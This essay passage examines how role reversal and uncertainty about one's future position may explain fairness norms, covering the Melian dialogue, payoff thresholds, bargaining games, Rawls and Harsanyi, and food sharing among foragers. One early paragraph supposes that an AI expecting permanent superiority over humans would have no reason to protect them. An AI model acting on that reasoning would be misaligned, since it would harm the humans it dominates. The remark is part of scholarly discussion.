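# Role reversal and uncertainty about one's future position as sources of fairness norms

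## The role-reversal argument and the terms it uses

Fairness norms are shared rules about how people should divide things and how far the strong may press their advantage. Some evolutionary explanations of these norms rely on role reversal, in which someone in the stronger position moves into the weaker one, or the reverse. Anyone might later fall ill, have bad luck or face a larger group, so a norm that protects the weak can benefit even people who are strong when they follow it. These explanations often also rely on uncertainty about position, which means not knowing which position one will hold when a norm applies.

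The argument is much older than evolutionary theory. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens landed an army on Melos, a Spartan island colony that had at first stayed neutral. The Athenian historian Thucydides recounts the talks between the two sides in Book 5 of his history, which Fordham University hosts in Richard Crawley's translation. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. They told the Melians that right matters only between equals in power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appealed to Athens' own interest. They asked Athens not to destroy "our common protection", by which they meant the freedom of anyone in danger to plead for fair treatment. They added that Athens had as much of a stake in this protection as anyone, because its own fall would bring terrible vengeance.

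The argument did not persuade the Athenian envoys, who replied, "The end of our empire, if end it should, does not frighten us." They reasoned that a rival empire such as Sparta treats the defeated less harshly than rebellious subjects do, and that Athens would accept the risk of revolt. Melos held out until the winter and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live on the island.

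Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, reads the Melian plea as a request for leniency that Athens might one day need itself, and the Athenian reply as a claim that Athens would never be in the same danger as Melos. The exchange is an early and unusually clear statement of the role-reversal argument and the obvious reply to it. It is poor evidence about what motivates great powers, because Thucydides was in exile at the time and composed the speeches himself. The generals also had orders from the Athenian assembly, as Bosworth points out, and were not going to sail home just because the Melians had shown the expedition to be unjust.

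The reversal came eleven years later, in 405 BC. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that when news of a naval disaster reached Athens, nobody in the city slept, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. The Corinthians and Thebans, among others, wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused because Athens had done Greece great service in the Persian wars, and settled for the demolition of the long walls, the surrender of all but twelve ships, and obedience in foreign policy. The Melians were therefore right about the risk, though the Athenians had judged Sparta correctly. Nobody can know whether mercy at Melos would have softened the Corinthians and Thebans. The service that Xenophon's Spartans cite was some 75 years old and had nothing to do with how Athens treated small islands.

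The evolutionary version of the argument does not need the debate. Suppose that people who protect the weak while they are strong tend to receive protection when they become weak themselves. Over enough such reversals, they end up better off than people who grab what they can, and their habits spread, whether or not any of them could explain why. But an AI system that expected to remain superior to humans permanently would not expect to benefit in this way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on how evolutionary forces might shape AI, argues that many other sources of human cooperation will also fail to improve relations between humans and AIs and may even backfire.

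### When protecting the weak pays

Let a norm cost a strong party *c* on each occasion and give a weak party *b*. Let *q*, the chance of reversal, be the share of future occasions on which an agent expects to be in the weaker position. The agent then receives *b* on a share *q* of occasions and pays *c* on the remaining 1 − *q*. Its average gain per occasion is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*

and the norm pays whenever *qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*. Adding *qc* to both sides gives *q*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, or

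*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

In the genetic version, the units are offspring. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes cooperation as selfish replicators giving up some of their reproductive potential to help one another. This sacrifice is the *c* in the formula. In the cultural version, the units are whatever makes a person look successful to others.

Help is often worth much more to the receiver than the giver loses by providing it, so take *b* = 9 and *c* = 1. The threshold is then 1/10, and an agent that expects to be weak on 10% of occasions breaks even. At 20% it gains 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 per occasion from the norm, and at 5% it loses 0.5. The argument can therefore apply even to people who are strong nearly all the time, if the receiver gains enough relative to the giver's loss. A nobleman who puts his chance of reversal at 2% would still favour a norm that gave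 the weak more than 49 times what he lost by following it.

If *q* = 0, the term containing *b* disappears, and the agent loses *c* on every occasion, however much the weak stand to gain. Raising *b* to 999 lowers the threshold to one in a thousand, but zero is still below it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a given strong party has, or believes it has, a small chance of reversal or none at all.

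The formula counts a unit of payoff the same whenever it arrives, but someone who is strong now and will be weak only in old age may care less about the later benefit. A negative answer also removes only one reason for fairness. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews a rival theory that the moral sense evolved because people needed others to recognise them as good partners for cooperation. That need can give even someone who is never weak a reason to be fair, as long as the weak have a decent outside option. An outside option is what a party can expect if it refuses the present deal and goes elsewhere.

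### Three conditions

The inequality depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that an agent will get *b* when weak if it keeps the norm, but not if it breaks it. The second is that the norm can't be applied selectively, so the strong must protect all of the weak or none. The argument therefore requires both of these conditions and a high enough chance of reversal, and there are everyday cases in which exactly one of the three is missing.

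**Chance of reversal.** A family owns the only block of flats in a village and will never need to rent, so charging fair rents only costs it money. This is true even though the law requires the same lease for every tenant, and even though the neighbours would remember a decent landlord and gladly house one who lost everything.

**Link** is the condition that keeping the norm while strong makes a person more likely to receive protection when weak. It is missing when a young man on a crowded bus decides whether to follow the custom of standing up for the old. He can be fairly sure that he will be old one day, and the custom covers all old people. But passengers forty years from now won't know whether he stood up today, so standing up doesn't improve his chances of getting a seat then. If he cares only about his own comfort, his best policy is to stay seated now and hope that the custom lasts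 anyway.

**Coverage** is the condition that the norm cannot easily be rewritten to leave out the party in question. For example, the permanent staff of an office might take over one another's shifts during illness, because anyone may fall ill and colleagues remember who helped. These reasons do not lead them to include an agency cleaner, since they can limit the arrangement to themselves without losing anything.

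A weaker link between keeping the norm and being protected raises the threshold. If keeping the norm improves the agent's chance of protection by only one half, the expected benefit falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. If there is no link, even an agent that expects to be weak most of the time gains nothing by keeping the norm.

A failure of coverage works differently and is easier to miss. Even when *q* is far above the threshold and the strong have an excellent reason to keep a norm, that norm may exclude some people, who then get nothing from it. Someone who protects only those whose place he might one day take gives up less than someone who protects everybody, and is just as well protected himself. Unless leaving people out has some disadvantage of its own, the narrower norm serves him better. The role-reversal argument can therefore explain why a society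 is fair without explaining why it would be fair to everyone.

### Two bargaining games, and how strategies spread

Theorists test these ideas on small bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some sum, and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* summarises hundreds of experiments over some thirty years, in which proposers offered 40 to 50% on average and about half of responders rejected offers below 30%. By contrast, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. Some studies, such as *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), use a simpler mini-ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between one fair offer and one unfair offer.

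In the ultimatum game, the proposer has the better role if everyone wants money, which makes the game a useful model of strength and weakness. Role reversal means that the same player proposes on some occasions and responds on others.

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share and get it only if the demands together do not exceed the whole. Economists also call it the divide-a-dollar game, and *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* studies a more general form of it. Neither player starts with an advantage, yet unequal outcomes can be stable. If one player always demands 90%, the other does best by demanding 10%, and against a demand of 10% the first player cannot improve on 90%. Each demand is a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. So is every other division that uses up the whole, including an even split. Self-interest rules out waste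 but does not pick out the fair division, so something else has to explain why a population would settle on it.

The usual proposed explanation for how strategies spread is selection by payoff, in which strategies that earn more become more common. This selection can be genetic, when successful individuals leave more offspring who inherit their strategies, or cultural, when other people copy them. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) thinks that most habits spread by copying, as people imitate their more successful neighbours without understanding why the habits work. He compares this to riding a motorbike, which amounts to solving a hard problem in control mathematics, though riders don't need to know the mathematics.

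The standard model of the process is the replicator dynamics. If a strategy has a share *x* of the population and earns *f*, while the population as a whole earns *F* on average, the share changes at the rate

*x*(*f* − *F*).

Strategies that do better than average spread and the others shrink, so a norm can be good for everybody and still die out if those who ignore it do slightly better than those who keep it. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* uses a version of this model. It states that other rules based on copying should produce similar behaviour, but that players who learn by reinforcement from their own results, or who work out a best reply, might behave differently.

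### The veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance is a real or imagined situation in which people choose rules or shares without knowing which position will be theirs. The best-known version is the philosopher John Rawls's. As Le Pargneux describes it, Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", where they do not know their class, wealth, health or intelligence and so cannot design rules to favour themselves. Rawls concludes that they would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is best, a rule known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi used the same device but reached the utilitarian conclusion that people with an equal chance of ending up as anybody would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare.

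Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers use different tests for accepting a norm. Suppose a share *q* of the places in a society are weak, and a proposed norm takes *c* from each strong person and gives *b* to each weak one. Harsanyi's chooser accepts the norm only if the average gain, *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*, is positive, which requires *q* to exceed *c* / (*b* + *c*). With *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, more than a tenth of the places must be weak. Rawls's chooser accepts the norm if at least one place is weak, provided that the norm does not leave the strong worse off than the weak were before it. Harsanyi's reasoning is therefore much closer to the evolutionary argument, which also uses averages.

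Binmore sides with Harsanyi on the logic, saying that Rawls avoids the utilitarian conclusion only by abandoning orthodox decision theory. But he thinks Rawls had a better sense of what people would actually agree to, and Binmore's own theory treats the original position as a stylised picture of something people already do when they divide things fairly. His more damaging complaint is that Rawls and Harsanyi both assume people will stick to the bargain once the veil lifts and each can see where he stands. Binmore regards the natural duty to comply, on which Rawls relies, as wishful thinking. Someone who turns out to be strong, with no prospect of being anything else, may agree that he would have accepted the norm behind the veil, but he still loses *c* every time he keeps it.

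The role-reversal argument avoids this trouble because it relies on real uncertainty about one's future position rather than imagined ignorance. It therefore applies only to people who have that uncertainty, whereas Rawls can ask even a hereditary king to reason as though he might have been born a peasant.

### A pressure and a value

So far the argument concerns pressures, which are circumstances in which fair behaviour benefits the people who practise it and so becomes more common. A value, by contrast, is a concern that its holder keeps for its own sake and would act on even when doing so left them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives an example in which the question of values need not come up. A vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a predator helps the others but puts itself at greater risk, so one would expect selection to favour monkeys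 that keep quiet. Biologists can look for whatever offsets the caller's added risk without deciding what, if anything, the monkey wants.

In people, pressures and values are hard to separate because a pressure can produce a value. The divide-a-lottery paper uses the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players act on their preferences, and those preferences spread or die out according to the material payoffs they bring. A taste for fairness can spread this way because it benefits the people who have it, even if they never think about whether it does.

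This affects what happens when *q* falls to zero. Someone who was fair only because he thought he might need fairness himself will stop as soon as he is sure he won't, while someone who has come to value fairness will stay fair even at a loss to himself. Selection may remove this value over generations, because those who lack it do better, but it depends on the payoffs people actually receive, not the ones they expect. While the chance of reversal is high, the two can behave in exactly the same way, and an observer can tell them apart only when one of them becomes certain that he will never be weak again.

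## Food sharing as insurance against bad luck and injury

Almost everyone who lives by hunting is in the weaker position some of the time. Even a good hunter comes home with nothing on many days, when a neighbour may have killed more than his family can eat. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote in 1940 that sharing comes easily in such a community because a person in need gets help "from him who may be in need tomorrow". Binmore quotes this passage and accepts it as the origin of food sharing, which is where his theory of fairness starts. He also answers an objection from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins that modern hunter-gatherers have a good deal of leisure and do not usually live on the edge of extinction. Binmore replies that bad years still come, and that even in a good year no hunter can count on a kill.

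### How pooling steadies the supply of food

Suppose *n* hunters put together what they catch each day and divide it equally. Let *s*² be the variance of one hunter's daily catch, a measure of how far it tends to stray from its average, and let *r* be the correlation between any two hunters' catches. If the hunters succeed and fail independently, *r* is 0. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 1. The variance of the total catch is *ns*² plus *rs*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of hunters. Dividing the catch by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the variance of each share is

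*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

Pooling does not give equally good hunters any more food in the long run. It only makes the supply steadier.

Take hunters who each succeed one day in four, and whose kills provide four daily rations of meat. A hunter on his own averages one ration a day, but he has no meat at all on three days out of four, and the variance of his catch is 3. If the hunters' luck is independent, pooling has these effects:

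| Hunters in the pool | Variance of each share | Days without meat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 32% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.3% |

The first few partners reduce variance the most. Sharing among four hunters removes three quarters of the original variance, and adding another sixteen removes only a further fifth of the original.

*Food Sharing* (Gurven and Jaeggi 2015), a review that draws on models Bruce Winterhalder and Eric Smith published in the 1980s, gives a similar example in which six foragers who each fail 60% of the time all fail together only 4.7% of the time. A 60% failure rate is realistic for the American tropics, where hunters succeed on 35 to 60% of outings. But the Hadza of Tanzania kill large game on only 4% of outings, so six Hadza hunters with independent results would all return without large game 78%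 of the time. Even if it shares fairly, a small camp cannot rely on large game for its daily food at that success rate.

Pooling also does little when everyone fails at once. If the hunters' catches have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a share among six hunters is 1.75, compared with 0.5 if their catches are uncorrelated, and adding more hunters can't bring it below 1.5. With a correlation of 1, it stays at 3, and all the hunters go hungry at the same time. Sharing with partners whose luck is different reduces this risk. Binmore thinks that in a really severe crisis, some members of a foraging band die and the others take refuge with neighbouring bands.

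A steadier food supply can help people leave more offspring even if the average stays the same. Schank (2021), in *A model of the evolution of equitable offers in n-person dictator games*, shows one way this could happen. In a dictator game, one player receives a resource and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Schank's simulated agents play such games repeatedly, and chance decides who gets the resource each time. The giver loses exactly as much as the receiver gains, so sharing doesn't increase the total. But an agent whose stock falls too far below the expected level has to wait longer before reproducing. Equal sharing spread in the simulations because groups of sharers ran short less often and so reproduced faster. The result depends on the population living in groups, so that sharers mostly benefit other sharers.

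### Two hunters of unequal skill

The pooling formula treats hunters as interchangeable, and real hunters are not. Suppose that two hunters succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that whenever only one of them makes a kill, he gives the other some meat. The gift costs him *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver. Usually *b* is larger, since a hungry family values its first meal more than a well-fed family values the leftovers. The first hunter receives meat on a share (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ of days and gives it on a share *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), so his average gain per day is

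(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂*b* − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)*c*.

If both succeed a quarter of the time, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, each gains an average of 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625 a day. A hunter with meat today could save 1 by keeping it all. But if that ends the arrangement for good, he loses an average of 0.5625 on every later day, so sharing is better as long as he values tomorrow's food at more than 64% of today's. Two patient hunters who expect to keep living near each other need no third party to enforce the arrangement.

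Vampire bats seem to do something similar. Binmore cites Gerald Wilkinson's 1984 research, which found that a bat will regurgitate blood for a regular roost-mate that is not a close relative, and is more likely to do so if that roost-mate has helped it before. A bat starves if it goes more than 60 hours without blood, so a meal can be worth far more to the hungry bat than to the one that gives it up. The bats recognise one another, which is apparently all a pair needs to keep the exchange going.

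Now let the first hunter succeed 90% of the time and the second 20%. The first gains 0.02*b* − 0.72*c* a day on average, which is positive only if *b* is more than 36 times *c*. This is the threshold from the previous section in another form. On days when only one of them has meat, the better hunter's chance of being the one in need, which is his chance of reversal, is 1/37. The weaker hunter gains at almost any ratio of *b* to *c*. A hunter who never fails loses (1 − *p*₂)*c* a day on average, however hungry his partner gets.

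A smaller inequality can also make sharing a bad deal for the better hunter. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and a partner who succeeds a quarter of the time, a hunter stops gaining from sharing once his own success rate passes 57%. If bad luck in hunting were the only thing to insure against, we would expect the best hunters to share only with each other.

### Who gives meat to whom among the Ache

The best-known figures come from the Ache of eastern Paraguay, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s and continued to make long foraging trips after they settled. Kaplan and Hill (1985), in *Food Sharing among Ache Foragers*, studied who ate whose food on these trips, and Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002), in *From Forest to Reservation*, reanalysed the records. They relied mostly on four trips of 10 to 15 days with 17 to 48 people each, and the sample contains 5,609 observations of people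 eating. A hunter killed nothing on about 40% of days. Families gave away 89% of their meat, slightly more than the roughly 85% that an equal division would have required. At one time hunters also refused to eat from their own kills, because they believed that doing so would make them lose their ability to hunt.

The Ache pooled their meat very thoroughly. If they did so on the two-hunter pattern, families should also have given more to those who gave more to them. They did this with foods other than meat, where each extra time one family ate another's food went with about 0.8 extra times in the other direction. For meat there was no such relationship, and among families that were not close kin, the more meat one family got from another, the less it gave in return. Gurven and colleagues point out that one would expect this if meat simply goes from those who have it to those who don't.

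The trip lasted only two weeks, so a family could receive food in return later or from someone else. There is a little evidence that returns came from others, since families whose catch fed people more often also received a larger share of the meat that others gave away (a correlation of 0.46). But families that gave away a larger proportion of their catch did not receive a larger share.

In 1998 researchers collected similar data at Arroyo Bandera, a permanent Ache settlement of 117 people who got 80% of their calories from crops. Crops are much more predictable than game, so if insurance were the only reason for sharing, people should have shared much less. They did share with fewer families. A third of all pairs of families exchanged no food in about four months, compared with 3.4% of pairs on the foraging trips. But the proportion of food they gave away hardly changed, with the average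 family giving away 87% of what it acquired, including 78% of its crops. The settlement was also larger, and people there could eat in private behind wooden walls, so even the drop in the number of sharing partners may have had little to do with risk.

### Insurance without accounts

The missing repayments for meat are a less serious problem for the insurance account than they seem if people can insure each other without keeping track of debts. Maasai herders in East Africa deliberately do this through *osotua* ("umbilical cord") partnerships. Either partner may ask the other for livestock when he is in need, but only for as much as he needs. The other must give it if he can do so without endangering his own herd, and nobody owes anything afterwards. The Maasai also have *esile*, or debt, in which the borrower must return an animal at least as good as the one he received. A debt still unpaid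 at his death passes to his heirs.

*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) simulated pairs of households that followed either osotua or a rule of lending and repaying. Each household started with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to survive. Its herd grew by 3.4% a year on average, but droughts and diseases struck at random. Osotua pairs kept their herds alive longer than pairs that lent and repaid, and both did better than pairs that transferred nothing. Osotua pairs presumably outlasted lending pairs partly because a lender would not help a partner who still owed him animals, so two disasters in quick succession could ruin one household while the other had plenty to spare.

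However, if the simulated herders gave on fewer than 80% of the occasions when a partner asked and they were able to help, neither rule consistently beat having no transfers. Aktipis and colleagues also argue that neither kind of transfer is likely to be worthwhile, except perhaps among close kin, when everyone's needs come at the same time. When needs come at different but predictable times, keeping accounts works well. For example, someone who is always short on Tuesdays can agree to an even exchange with someone who is always short on Fridays. Helping according to need works better when nobody can tell who will be short next.

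This makes the lopsided flows of Ache meat easier to understand, since a run of bad luck for one partner also makes osotua transfers lopsided. But the two simulated households had the same herds and faced the same odds. A herder with reliably better pasture than his partner would be in the same position as the hunter who succeeds 90% of the time, and not keeping accounts would not make the arrangement any better for him.

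### Illness and injury

Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) suggest in *It's a Wonderful Life* that the best hunters insure themselves against illness and injury by giving food away while they are healthy and receiving it when they are too ill or badly hurt to hunt. Skill does little to protect them from snakebite or a broken ankle. In preliminary data from Arroyo Bandera, Ache adults were sick on about 6.5% of days, and Efe foragers in Central Africa complained of some ailment on more than a fifth of days.

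In a rough calculation with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the hunter who succeeds 90% of the time loses 0.64 units a day by sharing with the one who succeeds 20% of the time, or 64 units over a hundred days. Suppose that each man is ill on 6.5% of days, independently of the other. Then the good hunter is ill while his partner is well on about six days in a hundred, and his partner is ill while he is well on about six others. To make up the good hunter's loss, a day's help during illness has to benefit the sick man by about 10.5 units more than the helper gives up. A benefit that large is plausible when the food keeps someone alive, but not when he only has a headache.

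To test the idea, the researchers asked 50 adults at Arroyo Bandera about the last time they had been so badly hurt that they had to stay in bed. They described 39 episodes, mostly illnesses, with some injuries and a few births. On average, the patients had received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people. Those who normally gave away a larger proportion of the food they produced got more food from more people. How much someone produced made little difference. High producers who kept more for themselves got less help than low producers who gave nearly everything away, even though the high producers had given more than four times as much food by weight.

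This is fairly direct but thin evidence that generosity in good times brings protection in bad ones, the condition called link in the previous section. Only three people were high producers with stingy habits, and everyone was recalling a single episode. Gurven and colleagues also could not rule out that people are generous because they expect to be ill. They acknowledge that it isn't clear whether the help was enough to make up for giving so much food away. Some generous people may share food all their lives and never need help in return.

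*Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults* (Sugiyama, 2004) reports histories of childhood illness and injury among the Shiwiar, who live by foraging and gardening. About half of those with data on the length of disability had been through a crisis that would probably have killed them without prolonged care. More than 80% were born after a parent had survived such a crisis, so most of them would probably not exist if their parents had gone without care. But parents have good evolutionary reasons to nurse a sick child even if nobody repays them. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much care is worth than of why people outside the family would provide it.

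### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative is tolerated theft, which some researchers call tolerated scrounging. A hungry man will fight harder for a piece of meat than a full man will fight to keep it, so the full man gives it up to avoid a quarrel that isn't worth having, and expects nothing back. Kaplan and Hill found that Ache sharing of meat and honey fitted both this explanation and reciprocity over time. Other Ache habits are harder to explain as tolerated theft, because people have little reason to gather food for scroungers. On the forest trips, families kept only about 1,500 to 2,000 calories of their foods other than meat, even when they had brought in ten times as much, and Gurven and colleagues conclude that they often collected such food intending to give it away.

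Food given on demand can also be repaid. Schnegg (2015), in *Reciprocity on Demand*, studied food transfers in north-western Namibia, where anyone may ask anyone else for food and usually gets it. In practice, people often asked their neighbours, and the resulting network of transfers was highly reciprocal.

Kristen Hawkes (1991) proposed a different motive in *Showing off*. She argues that men may do better by feeding many companions who then treat them favourably than by providing for their own families. This would explain why Ache men go after game, the food that the Ache share most widely. The favours might include political support, sexual partners or extra attention to the hunter's children. Unlike insurance, this motive could explain sharing by a man who never failed at hunting and never needed food from others, since he would be the best at showing off. Among the Hadza, Stibbard-Hawkes,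 Attenborough and colleagues (2020) found no evidence in *To the hunter go the spoils?* that well-reputed hunters or their wives were better nourished, which would have been a sign of better long-term access to food. If good Hadza hunters get a return, it seems to come in some other form, perhaps prestige or help when they are ill.

Helping kin explains much food sharing, especially the feeding of children, who cannot repay it for many years. But kin also reciprocate. At Arroyo Bandera, the tendency to give to those who gave was stronger between close relatives than between other families. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, likewise found that most pairs of children who shared food did so in both directions, whether or not they were related.

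Hunters may also trade meat for tools, labour or other services. Here too, someone who remains the better hunter for life has a reason to share, as long as other people have something he wants. Gurven and Jaeggi note that researchers have rarely studied such exchanges formally in small-scale societies, so it is unclear how much sharing they account for.

Binmore's own description of how modern foraging bands enforce sharing is more awkward for the role-reversal argument than any of these rivals. The band relentlessly mocks a hunter who keeps his meat, and ostracizes him if he persists. The evolutionary psychologists Erdal and Whiten concluded from a survey of more than a hundred studies that sharing goes beyond what kinship or reciprocity can explain. Binmore answers that the band runs a mutual insurance scheme and punishes anyone who won't take part. He may well be right, but then role reversal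 explains only why most members want the scheme. The best hunter may object, but he takes part because the others together are stronger than he is. He would have no reason to if he could defy them or live just as well somewhere else. Binmore thinks prehistoric hunters often could leave, so he expects early sharing to have looked more like the bats' arrangement.

### People who cannot repay

Foragers feed people who rarely bring in food. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a case study from Siberia, notes that much sharing goes one way because skilled or lucky hunters regularly have more to give than people who hunt badly or not at all. At Arroyo Bandera, families that gave more food in total did not get more back, so some must have been net producers and others net consumers. Gurven and Jaeggi add that pregnant women often get meat first although they work less, and that small families often give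 more and receive less than large ones.

Insurance against a failed hunt cannot explain lasting support for a poor hunter. *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation* suggests a possible explanation. The study computed the best sharing networks for several aims, and exchange among hunters was highly reciprocal only when the aim was to reduce variability in the food supply. It suggests that hunters in a large community may first insure one another and then each feed a group of other people, partly out of concern for their welfare. The insurance scheme would then have only a few members, and everyone else would depend on what those members chose to share.

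A hunter has reason to want a rule that feeds people through long disabilities, because he may be disabled himself one day. But a rule that fed only people who had been generous while they could would protect him just as well and require him to give away less food. The Ache interviews are partly consistent with this narrower rule. Two patients, one laid up for two months and the other for four years, each reported receiving food from nine people, far more than the average. Both were in the generous group, and Gurven and colleagues note that it is unclear how a stingy person would have fared. However, the seventeen people who produced little and gave little still got more help than the three stingy high producers, perhaps because their neighbours made some allowance for those with less to give.

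Women over 35 did worst. On average, 1.7 people brought each of them food, compared with 3.4 for each of the ten youngest men, though the sample included only six such women. The difference matched the relative status of the two groups on Ache reservations. Binmore recalls nineteenth-century reports that nomadic tribes in North America abandoned their infirm and elderly when times became hard. Such behaviour fits his theory that people without power come to count for less when others divide the food, but not the claim that foragers share strictly according to need. In hard times, everyone's catch is also likely to fail together, so the healthy have little to spare and gain the least from pooling.

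## Binmore's account of how insurance became a sense of fairness

Two hunters can insure each other without any idea of fairness, because each only has to remember that he may come home empty-handed, without considering what life is like for the other. Binmore tries to explain how people got from this kind of prudence to asking what would be fair to someone else. He developed his theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), shortened it in *Natural Justice* (2005), and summarised it in a lecture, *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007).

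### Too many stable arrangements

The theory starts from the folk theorem, a result about repeated games. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players, Adam and Eve, each choose to act as a dove or a hawk. Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get 1 each, but a hawk who meets a dove gets 3 and the dove gets nothing. In a single game, each player does better as a hawk whatever the other does. If they expect to keep playing, however, each can punish a cheat by playing hawk from then on, which limits the cheat to 1 a round. According to the folk theorem, patient players who can observe each other can sustain any feasible arrangement that gives both of them more than 1 a round on average.

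Permanent peace, which gives each player 2 per round, is one such arrangement. If Adam instead plays hawk in every third round and Eve tolerates it, he averages about 2.33 and she about 1.33. That is still better for her than permanent war, so this arrangement is stable too. Binmore concludes that the hard question about cooperation is which of the many stable arrangements a group will settle on. A leader could choose one, but he thinks our foraging ancestors had no leaders. They needed some other quick way to decide who gets how much of a dish or who goes first through a gap, and he thinks fairness evolved for this purpose.

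Binmore also uses role reversal to explain why members of a group usually punish one another lightly, because the next offender may be oneself, a friend or a relation. His extreme example is Napoleon's exile to Elba, since "any ruler may be overthrown". By contrast, middle-class people never expect to steal a pizza, and he thinks this is why California adopted its harsh "three strikes" rule for repeat offenders. These examples only illustrate the idea that people are more lenient when they are more likely to end up in the offender's position.

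### From one's own bad luck to another person's life

Binmore imagines a time when Adam and Eve forage separately and need a rule for dividing food on days when only one of them is lucky. They agree on the rule before either knows who that will be. If both are equally likely to be lucky, each cares as much about the unlucky person's share as about the lucky person's. Binmore calls this a veil of uncertainty. Adam and Eve don't have to pretend not to know who will be lucky, because they really don't know.

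Relatives would have found such pacts easiest to reach, because evolution already gives animals a stake in their relatives' welfare. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a full cousin's reproductive success should count for one eighth as much as one's own. Family members were therefore used to both picturing their own possible futures and giving some weight to what happened to others.

The next step combines these two habits. Adam asks what he would want if he were Eve, with her tastes and in her circumstances, instead of what he would want if he were unlucky. He knows he can't become Eve, but if both of them reason this way, they arrive at the bargain they would have struck if someone were about to reassign their identities at random. This is Rawls's original position, applied to everyday disputes instead of the basic institutions of a society. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore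 (2006) claims only that evolution leads to the same outcome as if people had held such negotiations in their heads, which he doesn't believe they do.

Binmore guesses that the habit then spread beyond the family by mistake. Someone misreads the signs and treats a stranger as a brother, or a single meeting as the first of many. Selection usually works against such mistakes, but occasionally people who treat each other as family happen upon an arrangement that is also stable between strangers, and then the habit can last. Binmore adds that people who dealt regularly only with relatives would have had no other model for dealing with newcomers who married into the clan.

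### The Meeting Game

Binmore uses an example to compare ideas of a good bargain. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, and if they cannot agree, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Ślepowroński (2025) reproduces the payoffs in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, and the other columns can be calculated from them.

| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Sum of payoffs | Product of gains |
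|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | 36 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 42 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 50 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 51 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 52 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 54 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 56 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 58 | 576 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 52 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | 46 | – |

Adam would rather stay at home than go to location 1, and Eve would rather stay at home than go to location 10. The egalitarian solution is location 6, where they each gain 24. The utilitarian solution is location 8, where the payoffs add up to 58, the highest total. The Nash bargaining solution is location 7, between the two, where the product of the gains is largest. It predicts what two rational people with equal bargaining power would agree to face to face, without any thought of fairness.

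### When nobody enforces the deal

Behind a veil of ignorance, someone with an even chance of becoming Adam or Eve would gain 26 on average at location 8 but only 24 at location 6, so both parties would choose location 8. This is Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, and Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, accepts it when an outside power enforces the agreement.

Without that power, nothing binds the two parties to the first result. When the veil lifts, the one who finds that she is Eve gains only 16, and she would rather draw again for a chance at Adam's 36. In a comment published with the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden explains that Binmore lets each party demand a re-run after finding out who she has become. A bargain survives such demands only if neither role is worse than the other, so the gains have to be equal, as they are at location 6. A new draw for location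 8 would still be better on average than the guaranteed 24 at location 6, but whoever drew Eve's role would reject the result.

In this argument, the veil on its own leads to the utilitarian answer. Equality comes from the loser's power to back out, which depends more on having a decent outside option than on role reversal. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, points out that slaves cannot walk away from a social contract. He suggests that this may be why societies between the foraging and industrial eras, many of which relied on slavery, were so unequal.

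Binmore also counts strong peer pressure as enforcement, so it would lead to utilitarian norms just as a benign leader would. Yet the foragers he describes mock and ostracize stingy hunters, which is surely strong peer pressure. In 2001 Binmore acknowledged that unless prehistoric bands were so anarchic that each pair had to police its own agreements, any match between his egalitarian result and modern experiments would be a coincidence. Nobody can observe those bands, so an important part of the theory depends on a guess about them.

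### How power gets into a fair outcome

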